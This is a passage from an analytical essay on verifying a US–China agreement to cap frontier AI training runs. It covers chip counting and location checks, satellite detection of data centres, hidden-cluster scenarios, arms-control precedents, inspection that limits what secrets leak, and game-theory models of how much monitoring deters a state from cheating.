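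The sixth layer is national intelligence, gathered through spies, intercepted communications and hacking. Countries can collect it without permission, and it can cover everything from chip purchases to conversations among officials. But the other parties may have to trust the findings without seeing the evidence, as they did when the United States accused China of a nuclear test without publishing most of its evidence. Smaller countries that joined an agreement would depend on American intelligence about China and Chinese intelligence about the United States.

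### Counting chips by hand

Sceptics can reasonably assume that a cheating state would be very capable. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also take the main threat to be a state with ample money and expertise that is actively trying to defeat the inspectors. On that assumption, they find that most of the methods they examined are years from use, but they argue that greater access can often replace missing technology.

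The simplest method is for inspectors to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start this immediately. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further, arguing that it would be extremely difficult to conduct an unapproved training run unnoticed if inspectors could question staff and examine hardware and records. That is plausible for sites inspectors can enter, but inspections give little help with sites that inspectors don't know exist.

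Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. New chips could help by answering signals from servers around the world, because the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from the server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's signal is at most about 1,000 kilometres away by cable, since the delay covers the trip both ways. The chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

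Inspectors could also make known chips less useful for training. For example, they could let a group of 128 chips communicate freely with each other but limit the group's connection to anything outside it. Enough data would get through to answer users' questions, but not enough to train a large model efficiently across many groups. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips, but nobody would have to reveal their code. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only small changes to existing technology.

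### What needs no permission

Satellite images are best for spotting large data centres, because these need more conspicuous cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100 chips use about 10 megawatts and fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but need large cooling towers or chillers. Only about 3% of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on a building this small would be unusual. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chiller as a supermarket or hospital, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

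An automated classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. They acknowledge that this is a single analysis using public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. The analysis also tested the classifier on sites that nobody was trying to hide, which are much easier to find than secret ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* likewise uses two well-known, publicly announced sites as case studies, one in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in the United States.

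Outside observers would have many legitimate sites to sort through in China. According to SpaceNews, the intelligence firm Strider Technologies counted more than 250 AI data centres that China had built or announced. A satellite image might show that one of them had grown, but not whether the new hall was being used to train a forbidden model or run a popular chatbot.

Supply-chain records help outsiders estimate how many chips a country has. One company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), and only three firms supply most of the specialised memory they use. But smuggling already makes the totals for China very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute, with a 90%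 range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Prosecutors and journalists had alleged specific cases totalling nearly 300,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered; Epoch AI's assumptions run from 10% to 80%.

Investigators can gather evidence of chip smuggling without China's help. US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some chip shipments, according to a Reuters report relayed by Fortune (2025). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China's customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. This comparison relies on import figures that China could stop publishing.

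An agreement could also protect these methods. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015 in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* They found ten clauses that barred the parties from interfering with each other's satellites and similar monitoring, and seven that banned concealment. All seventeen were in bilateral treaties, so an agreement between the United States and China would have good precedents. If it banned concealment, hiding a large data centre would be a violation whatever the chips inside were used for.

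| Method | What it could reveal | Needs China's consent? | Usable in 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in chips | what each chip computes | yes | not reliably |
| Network taps | work that doesn't match declarations | yes | not reliably |
| Power sensors and reruns | large amounts of undeclared computation | yes | not reliably |
| Whistleblower programmes | any violation insiders know of | for regular contact with staff | yes |
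| Staff interviews | any violation insiders know of | yes | yes |
| National intelligence | potentially anything | no | yes |
| Chip counts and cameras | number of chips at declared sites | yes | yes |
| Satellites | sites above about 10 megawatts | no | yes |
| Foreign trade and factory records | chips and parts made abroad | no | yes, with large errors |

Methods that work without the country's consent are good at finding chips and large buildings but reveal little about what happens inside them. Outsiders therefore can't use them to check a cap on training runs, except where a site is so large that its existence alone breaks the rules.

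### A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips

If a government secretly assembled 100,000 H100s, the chips would draw about 70 megawatts and the whole cluster about 150 megawatts, as much as roughly 120,000 American homes, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $3 billion, before buildings, networking or power. The cluster could complete the trillion-parameter training run from the earlier example, at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, in 26 days, and a run of 10²⁷ operations in about 290 days.

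Newer chips would make the cluster smaller. By Epoch AI's estimates, the chips that Nvidia will ship in 2026 each have almost four times the rated performance of an H100, so about 26,000 would be enough. At $40,000 each, roughly the price of Nvidia's B300, they would cost about $1 billion. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, a Chinese chip, has about half the performance of an H100, so the government would need 200,000 of them, for around $4 billion if each costs $20,000. The Huawei cluster would probably need more electricity too. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's 384-chip system draws nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia systems.

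Trade and production totals probably wouldn't expose the cluster. It amounts to 15% of Epoch AI's central estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, or 11% of Huawei's expected output for 2026. The range of the smuggling estimate is wide enough to fit thirteen such clusters. A specific purchase or shipment might still reveal it, especially if a smuggler were caught and talked.

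The electricity is harder to disguise, because AI training uses a lot of it day and night. But so do aluminium smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines, some of which draw up to 500 megawatts. Investigators could use power records to decide where to look, but not to confirm that a site was training AI, and in China the government controls the records. Analysts might spot construction work, power lines and cooling equipment in satellite images, particularly if they compared images over several months. Teague and colleagues think a government would be more likely to put such a site underground or inside an ordinary-looking industrial building than under water.

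Large training runs are hard to hide partly because they need frequent repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Some would need only a software restart, but others would require technicians to replace parts or clean and reconnect cables. A country would therefore have to hide the regular movement of staff and spare parts as well as the original construction.

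Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a cluster this large would be difficult to hide, but that nobody could completely rule out a hidden one. That seems right. Each sign has an innocent explanation, but an intelligence agency that found several in the same place would have good reason to demand an inspection. Nobody has measured how often this would work, and a government that finished its training run in 26 days might already have the model when inspectors arrived.

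### Why the limits get harder to check

How well outsiders could check a cap depends on how high governments set it. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposals to ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to reach a limit, again assuming 40% efficiency.

| H100s | Approximate power | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ | Can satellites identify the site if nobody conceals it? |
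| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years | no |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years | rarely |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years | usually |
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days | yes |

A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP suits the available methods fairly well, since any site that could break it within a year is enormous. But a site that looks like a supermarket from above could break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, so inspectors would have to rely on tracking nearly every chip to enforce it.

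Limits on training computation have to be lowered over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. The leading developers don't publish how fast this is happening in 2026. Suppose the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. A capability that takes 10²⁷ operations in 2026 would then take about 4 × 10²⁵ in 2029, which a site with 10,000 H100s could perform in under four months. A limit kept at 10²⁷ would be easy to check, but it would no longer stop anyone from building the system it was meant to prevent.

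Better hardware also shrinks the sites. Nvidia says its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the previous generation. If that holds in practice, a cluster that would have drawn 50 megawatts with the older chips would draw about 9 with Rubin, just below the level at which satellites reliably identify data centres. Export controls slow this down for China, but they also make China rely more on chips that outsiders can't count.

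Developers can also gain capability by giving a finished model more time to work on a problem. As a rule of thumb, a model with N parameters needs about 2 × N operations per token it produces. A trillion-parameter model that wrote ten million tokens while working on one problem would use 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a four-millionth of the operations used to train it. No threshold on training compute would cover this use. Using the model this way on millions of problems would still take many chips, so a rule about total chip use would cover it better than a rule about training.

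Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from use. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and developers adjust it according to the results. Much of the computation goes into the attempts, which look like ordinary use. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* warns that restricting communication between chips might therefore slow this kind of training much less than inspectors expected. That weakens the case for the 128-chip groups, which work by blocking the heavy communication between chips that conventional training needs.

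Spreading the work over several sites threatens satellite monitoring more directly. Scher and Thiergart worry that sites with around 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. Each site would use about 5 megawatts, and the hidden cluster in the example would become twenty fairly unremarkable buildings. Public demonstrations are still far from this scale. Covenant-72B, a model trained in this way, has 72 billion parameters and used about 20 separate groups of chips, whereas a frontier run might need thousands. Dividing the work also requires more buildings, staff and deliveries, any of which could reveal the project. It doesn't reduce the number of chips, which is a good argument for counting chips.

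Chinese chips are the main weakness in that approach. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The share matters a lot for who wins a race, but the absolute number matters more for verification, and the equivalent of 880,000 H100s would fill almost nine clusters like the one in the example. About two-thirds of these chips probably use memory made in China, so foreign suppliers' records already miss most of them. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, and memory still limits production. But China's memory output is growing quickly, so foreign records will cover less of its chip production each year.

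Chip factories will be visible for much longer than data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret plant for frontier chips infeasible today, and expect that even a future one would be larger and easier to find than the clusters it supplied. If China consented, inspectors could count chips as they left the factories. One precedent is the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, where thirty Americans lived beside the plant for thirteen years and, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, watched every truck that came out. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Equivalent inspections for AI would need inspectors at Chinese chip and memory plants and at the plants that supply the United States, most of which are in Taiwan and South Korea.

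Even complete chip counts wouldn't let governments enforce a fixed limit on capability forever. Baker and colleagues expect that violations will eventually take so little computation that countries will need other defences. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems while countries build those defences. Governments could gain time by slowing chip production or restricting research into more efficient training, but the research would be far harder to monitor than the chips.

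Preparation has to start well before an agreement does. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Counting chips is the most urgent of these, because if inspectors track every new chip from the factory, they only have to search for those made earlier. Each year without a count leaves more chips to find, and Huawei alone will add 1.5 million in 2026.

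## Why inspection exposes secrets, and how much doubt governments accept

An inspector who counts chips as they leave a Huawei factory also learns how fast the factory works and how many of its chips fail. Governments may therefore refuse inspections that would work, even if they don't plan to cheat. They may also allow inspections but decide the results aren't convincing enough. In either case, Dodge and Hochberg's fourth premise would hold in practice, even though inspectors would know how to find a violation.

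### Enough access to reassure, but not enough to harm

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that governments seldom limit their weapons, even though arms races cost both sides so much, because inspections reveal more than whether a rival is complying. Someone who checks a military base for banned missiles may also learn how best to attack it, and no government can credibly promise a rival that it won't use what it has learned. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but this doesn't explain why a government that isn't cheating would refuse to prove it by allowing inspections.

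In their model, one country might arm in secret while a rival watches it. Leaving out a discount for the future, the country that could arm will keep a deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

where λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the rival detects it if it hasn't yet succeeded, S is the most the rival can offer as a reward for compliance, G is what the new weapons would be worth, and k is what the programme costs. (A programme that succeeds gives itself away, which is why λ also appears on the left.) Suppose, as an illustration, that λ is 0.2, S is 2 and k is 0.4. If the weapons would be worth 6, inspectors need a 25% chance of catching the programme in each period. If the weapons would be worth 10, they need a 75% chance.

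Those figures are the minimum transparency a deal needs. There is also a maximum, because a rival that learns too much would do better to attack or arm itself than to keep the deal. If the maximum were 60%, the two countries could agree to forgo weapons worth 6 but not weapons worth 10. Anyone who thinks superintelligence would be decisive should expect the range of acceptable transparency to be narrow or empty, because G would be very large.

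If inspections revealed only cheating, the upper limit would disappear and a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat. The chances of an agreement therefore depend a lot on whether engineers can design inspections like that.

One of Coe and Vaynman's examples is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing UN inspectors. To be sure that the programmes were over, inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the Special Security Office, which had helped to hide the programmes and was also responsible for protecting Saddam. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup, so Saddam had good reason to keep inspectors away. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons,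 and that belief contributed to the invasion of 2003.

Democracies have refused inspections too. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of armies and air forces partly because its own were weak. It had guaranteed France's security against Germany, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried that inspectors would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard". The United States feared that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines. The same powers did agree to limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards.

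The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on inspections both could accept in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a whole class of land-based missiles. The Americans first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The two sides settled for much narrower access, including permanent monitoring of one missile factory on each side. The banned SS-20 missile also looked just like the permitted SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that the two carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart with a neutron detector and didn't need to see the SS-25's design.

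The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but they are only a few cases, and other explanations fit some of them. Iraq is an extreme example because the country demanding inspections was trying to overthrow Iraq's government. The INF case is probably the most useful for AI because the rivalry barely changed between the two rounds of talks, while the proposed inspections became much narrower.

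### Where AI belongs among dual-use technologies

Some technologies make this trade-off much worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) attributes the difference to two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, which depends on what the technology looks like, how people make and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it between uses. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors need more access when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and they learn more unrelated secrets when the technology is highly integrated.

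Long-range missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets over time. In 1964 the superpowers tried to freeze their missile numbers, but the Soviet Union launched satellites and nuclear missiles with the same boosters from the same sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s most Soviet missiles sat in underground silos that looked nothing like a space-launch site, and the United States stopped asking for inspections. The two papers, both co-written by Vaynman, explain this change differently. The earlier one credits better satellites, while the later one says the missiles themselves had become easier to recognise. If the later explanation is right, governments could make an AI agreement easier to check by building data centres for different purposes in visibly different ways.

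| Technology | Can outsiders tell forbidden from permitted use? | How widely used? | What governments agreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missile silos, 1970s | yes | few uses | limits without inspections |
| Nuclear plants | not from outside | few uses | intrusive inspections |
| Warships, 1920s | yes | ships have many uses | limits without inspections |
| Biotechnology | rarely | very widely | a weapons ban without an inspection system |
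| Anti-satellite weapons, from the 1970s | rarely | very widely | nothing |
| AI in weapons | rarely | very widely | nothing binding |
| Very large AI training sites | often, if the rule concerns size | very widely | nothing yet |

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone", and they put AI in it. Biotechnology is there too. A fermenter, for example, can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and it is often in a factory full of commercial secrets.

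Their classification of AI is a prediction rather than a finding. The 24 technologies in their data are all weapons or weapon platforms, and they deliberately left out components such as microprocessors. They discuss AI only in their conclusion, where they mean military systems whose purpose outsiders could discover only by examining the code. *Verification for International AI Governance* similarly predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in weapons.

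A cap on training runs would avoid much of this difficulty because it would apply equally to a model for a bank and one for an air force. Inspectors would only need to check whether a run exceeded the cap. In this respect, a very large data centre is more like a shipyard than a fermenter. Vaynman and Volpe count sixteen technologies that are widely used but whose military and civilian uses are easy to distinguish. Governments limited many of them, usually relying on their own intelligence or restricting where inspectors could go. Smaller training runs would still be in the dead zone.

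A rule that covers civilian and military uses alike also sacrifices civilian benefits. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers could have made limits on tanks easy to check by banning all motor vehicles, but they would have had to give up civilian cars and lorries too. A training cap would require a milder sacrifice of the same kind, since it would deny companies their most profitable future models as well as restricting the armed forces.

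For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what countries do instead of what they possess. A government can notice a cyberattack on a power grid, for example, without inspecting a laboratory. But it can only respond to such violations after the damage is done.

### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that the problems of secrecy and doubt make each other worse. Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size and let each other monitor those runs, but could still train whatever they liked. Daley draws three warnings from the history of arms control: evidence of compliance is mixed with secrets, better monitoring can also mean better spying, and governments decide how much verification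 is adequate, whatever the instruments can do.

A government that fears spying hands over less data, so its rival is less sure that the government is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the first government fear spying even more.

AI would speed up the exposure of secrets through inspection. Software that could spot a secret training run could also infer sensitive information from routine reports. The dates of a laboratory's declarations might reveal how often it runs experiments, and a record of chip failures might show how reliable the country's computing is. A government would also have to consider what a rival's AI might extract from the same records in five years. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) made this point more broadly about small satellites, drones, AI and digital manufacturing. Whether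 such technology helps arms control depends partly on whether a country can show that inspectors learn only what it agreed to reveal.

Daley describes the loop convincingly but doesn't measure it, and the INF talks are a counterexample. The Americans reduced their demands once they thought about Soviet inspectors in their own factories, and the Soviet leadership decided that its generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. Daley also assumes that both governments want warning of what the other is doing, but a government that expected to win outright would have little reason to give any.

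### Monitoring that reveals only the answer

Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means designing the monitoring to show a rival whether a country is complying and as little else as possible. The inspected country should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Engineers would have to measure how much information leaks when inspectors ask many questions or combine the answers with other intelligence.

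Ideally, an inspection would work like what cryptographers call a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. An article in Lawfare suggests that related methods could let the United States and China check each other's compliance without giving up their secrets. But *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) notes mathematical limits on how quickly anyone can check some computations that consult an outside source of data, even when privacy doesn't matter.

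Secure chips offer a less perfect but more practical method. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an AI auditor that works inside a sealed part of a computer, reads confidential files and answers questions about them. A limit on the number of questions keeps the leakage to about 80 bits a session, roughly the answers to 80 yes-or-no questions. A thousand sessions could leak 80,000 bits, which is about 10 kilobytes, or several pages of text. That is far too little to copy a trillion-parameter model, but it might be enough to explain how a laboratory trained it.

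That design would also have to work on a far larger scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the sealed environments in AI chips are better suited to limited checks on a single chip than to a full frontier training run. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but none of the tasks involved a whole monitoring system under attack by a government.

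Cankaya's working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes that each government might both cheat and spy. In its design, the owner keeps the records that network taps make, and the foreign government gets only a short digital fingerprint of each one. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful, but it would expose any later change to the record. Inspectors later choose some records at random, the owner feeds them into an isolated computer, and the computer outputs only an answer in an agreed format.

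Neither side would have to trust the other's chips, because each would check the results on its own. This precaution is sensible because decades of talks between the United States and Russia never produced a chip design that both trusted, according to *If you can't trust then verify*. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

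Cankaya hasn't solved the problem of ambiguous errors. A fingerprint might fail to match because someone altered a record or because a cosmic ray flipped a bit. The agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every mismatch as cheating, but accepting every mismatch as a fault would give cheaters an excuse. Tests could show how often equipment fails when nobody has tampered with it, but governments would still have to choose how many failures to accept.

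It also matters who receives the inspectors' findings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have its technical body pass everything it learned to the United States and China. That would give both governments more confidence in the findings, but would also maximise what each could learn about the other's AI industry. A neutral body that reported only violations would be safer, though unusual between two countries. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* found that the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 verification arrangements in bilateral agreements. Governments also have to believe that the neutral body will report what it finds and that it will keep spies out, which the UN inspectors in Iraq failed to do.

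### Three inspections or seven

Early in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

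Calculating the odds of detection couldn't settle how many inspections were enough. Suppose 70 tremors a year looked suspicious and one of them was a secret test. Inspectors who picked sites at random would find it 4% of the time with three visits and 10% with seven. If better seismology cut the list to ten, the chances would rise to 30% and 70%. Three visits with good instruments would then be three times as likely to find the test as seven with poor ones. Whether a 30% chance is enough for a government depends on how much one secret test would matter and how badly the cheater wants to avoid exposure.

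The political scientist Nancy Gallagher, whose history of nuclear verification Daley draws on, argues that monitoring technology doesn't determine how much verification governments consider adequate. Opponents of a test ban emphasised that a country might muffle an explosion in a huge cavern. Supporters replied that this would be difficult and that getting caught would have serious consequences. Both sides made technical claims, but they couldn't determine from the scientific evidence how much risk to accept. Coe and Vaynman think Gallagher overstates the role of domestic politics. They argue that hawks can block agreements mainly because inspections strict enough to satisfy them would be dangerous to accept. The two explanations are compatible, and AI negotiators would probably have to deal with both problems.

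An agreement on training runs would provoke similar arguments. Opponents could point out that a country might split a run among twenty sites, or that a new training method might make the threshold obsolete. They would sometimes be right, but they could also keep proposing new ways a country could cheat until no possible agreement met their standard. Daley suggests that the parties agree beforehand on which kinds of cheating to test for, pay independent teams to attempt them, and publish the error rates, while keeping secret the details that would most help cheaters.

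The danger of a weapon only partly explains how strictly governments have monitored it. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 arms-control agreements from 0 to 100 on factors such as how much inspectors could see and whether visits were automatic. Agreements about more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but the ban on biological weapons scored only 19. START I, the 1991 American–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest, at 59. Wan and colleagues attribute the exceptions to the politics of each negotiation. They chose how to weight the factors during a two-day research event, so the exact scores mean little. It is still encouraging that two bitter rivals accepted some of the strictest checks on record.

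Politics at home can also change what a government will accept. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by unrest or a change of leader can make agreements possible, even ones that require intensive inspections between countries that expect each other to deceive. The Soviet Union changed its mind about inspections after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. A similar change in Washington or Beijing is possible, but nobody can plan an agreement around it.

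Scientists can work out how to verify an agreement before governments want one. From 1976 the Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and negotiators later built its ideas into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The group couldn't make governments want a ban, but much of the technical work was ready when they did. AI moves too fast for a twenty-year programme. Daley proposes short rounds of testing, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises, in which laboratories, chip makers and government agencies find out what a monitoring system can detect and what secrets it exposes.

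### Whether China has more to hide

Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to harm closed countries more than open ones, because rivals start out knowing less about closed countries. If China and the United States each made ten visits, the Americans would probably learn more, since so much about American data centres is already public. The Chinese government would be especially wary of letting foreigners into sites that also handle surveillance or censorship, just as Saddam Hussein guarded the office that protected him.

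American chip controls give China another reason for secrecy. Inspectors who found smuggled chips in Chinese data centres could help the United States trace the smugglers and cut off the supply. China would face a milder form of the Iraqi problem, because it would be admitting inspectors from a country that was trying to hold back China's AI industry. An agreement could let China declare smuggled chips without penalty. But the strict controls that Dodge and Hochberg favour would make China less willing to let anyone count its chips, which would help make their claim about verification come true.

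The United States has often been just as secretive. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections for a ban on anti-satellite weapons could "create an unacceptable risk" by disclosing information about American space systems. AI companies don't reveal much today either. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine providers and found that outsiders generally couldn't confirm that the model a company had evaluated was the one it was serving to customers. China would worry more about exposing its weaknesses, while the United States would worry more about losing its lead, because American developers are ahead and have valuable methods to protect.

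Both governments would probably try to keep inspectors out of their military and intelligence sites. Coe and Vaynman point out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran made a similar compromise, with close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases. Such an exemption would make an AI agreement much easier to sign, but each side would have to rely on satellites and spies to monitor the sites it had most reason to fear.

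## How long a country has to respond to secret cheating

A spy might eventually find a secret training project at one of those exempt sites, but by then the other country might have no time to respond. That is half of the sceptics' fifth premise. (The other half is that governments would lack the will to respond.)

A government tempted to cheat cares less about whether it will be caught than about how much it will have gained by then. If it has a decisive lead by the time it is caught, exposure does it little harm. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) cites a 1989 American paper on verifying the START treaty, which distinguished three steps: collecting information about cheating, judging whether the cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. An agreement can fail at any of these steps.

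The response window depends on how long a cheater needs to overtake its rival. If that takes 12 months and the rival needs two months to restart its own programme, inspectors have ten months to find the cheating. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s could train a trillion-parameter model in 26 days, but training one model isn't the same as overtaking a rival. Some of the cases in China's record took far longer than ten months. Scientists needed about five years to expose the CFC-11 cheating, and the United States publicly accused China of a nuclear test more than five years after the alleged explosion.

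### Why a paused leader stays ahead for so long

According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the United States leads China by about four to eight months, but China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. (The project is a forecasting group that also wrote Plan A, a proposal for a long US–China pause.) Much of China's progress comes from training models on the outputs of American ones and using algorithms that Americans discovered, so Chinese developers would gradually run out of things to copy if the Americans stopped.

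Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, puts this into a formula. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months, where G is the gap in capability, a is how far the follower's own research takes it each month, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that it closes each month by borrowing from the leader.

Suppose the follower is 100 points behind, its own research adds 3.4 points a month, and borrowing closes the remaining gap at a rate of 13.3% a month. The follower starts by gaining 16.7 points a month and would catch up in six months at that speed. But borrowing adds less as the gap shrinks, so by the time the follower is 50 points behind, it is gaining only about 10 points a month. It is still 31 points behind after six months and catches up after 12 months.

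This explains how a six-month lead could take a year to close, but it doesn't confirm that it would, because Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project and calculated how much borrowing would produce it. In the full model, where growing compute and better AI speed up research, borrowing has to supply 81% of the follower's initial progress, but nobody has measured the real share.

If borrowing matters this much, a leader can extend its lead by protecting its models from theft and copying. Halving the rate of borrowing lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9 months. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, as chip controls might, lengthens it to 13.5 months. Supporters of chip controls could reasonably cite this as a reason to keep the controls during an agreement, despite their effect on China's willingness to accept inspections.

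### How much monitoring would deter cheating

Gan's agreement begins when AI can fully automate software engineering. Both countries stop improving their models but continue safety research, and each can secretly start improving its models again. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
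| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries race.

The payoffs come from assumptions about what each country values and fears. Survival is worth 1 and complete strategic control is worth 4. The countries share control equally unless one of them gets away with a breakout. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoff from cooperation is therefore

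0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

and the payoff from an unanswered breakout is

0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

An open race gives each country 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0. A country that keeps waiting while its rival advances gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6. If it discovers the breakout in time, it therefore does better to restart, which makes its threat to do so believable.

A cheater therefore gains 0.7 if nobody finds out in time (3.2 instead of 2.5) and loses 1.5 if somebody does (1.0 instead of 2.5). Since it would lose about twice as much as it could gain, even a modest chance of discovery is enough to deter it. The break-even point is about 32%:

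0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

To turn this into a requirement for inspectors, Gan assumes that evidence of a secret programme turns up at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance of at least one finding within a window of w months is

1 − e^(−mw)

Better monitoring raises m but costs more. Each country pays 27 × m in the example, and will refuse to join if that exceeds the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. Both conditions together are

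(1/w) × ln[(breakout − race) / (cooperation − race)] ≤ m ≤ (cooperation − race) / 27

The left side is the least monitoring that deters cheating, and the right side is the most that both countries will accept. With a window of 12 months, the minimum is ln(2.2/1.5) / 12, or about 0.032 findings a month. The maximum is 1.5/27, or about 0.056, so an agreement is possible with monitoring between these two rates.

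At the minimum rate of 0.032 findings a month, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme, well over twice the length of the window. They would still deter a government that had these payoffs and calculated its chances correctly. But a government that cheated anyway, perhaps because it valued dominance more than the example assumes, would have a 68% chance of succeeding.

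Many governments would want better odds than that. The most monitoring that both countries would pay for gives a 49% chance of timely detection. Raising the chance to 90% would take monitoring that produces about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times that maximum. In this example, deterring cheating would therefore take much less monitoring than reassuring a cautious senator. Even with adequate monitoring, racing remains a stable outcome if each country expects the other to race.

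### Why the agreement weakens with time

During the pause, both countries keep adding chips. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only every year, because it takes four times the compute to double the speed of research. The gap between the two countries' best models stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later has more chips and catches up faster.

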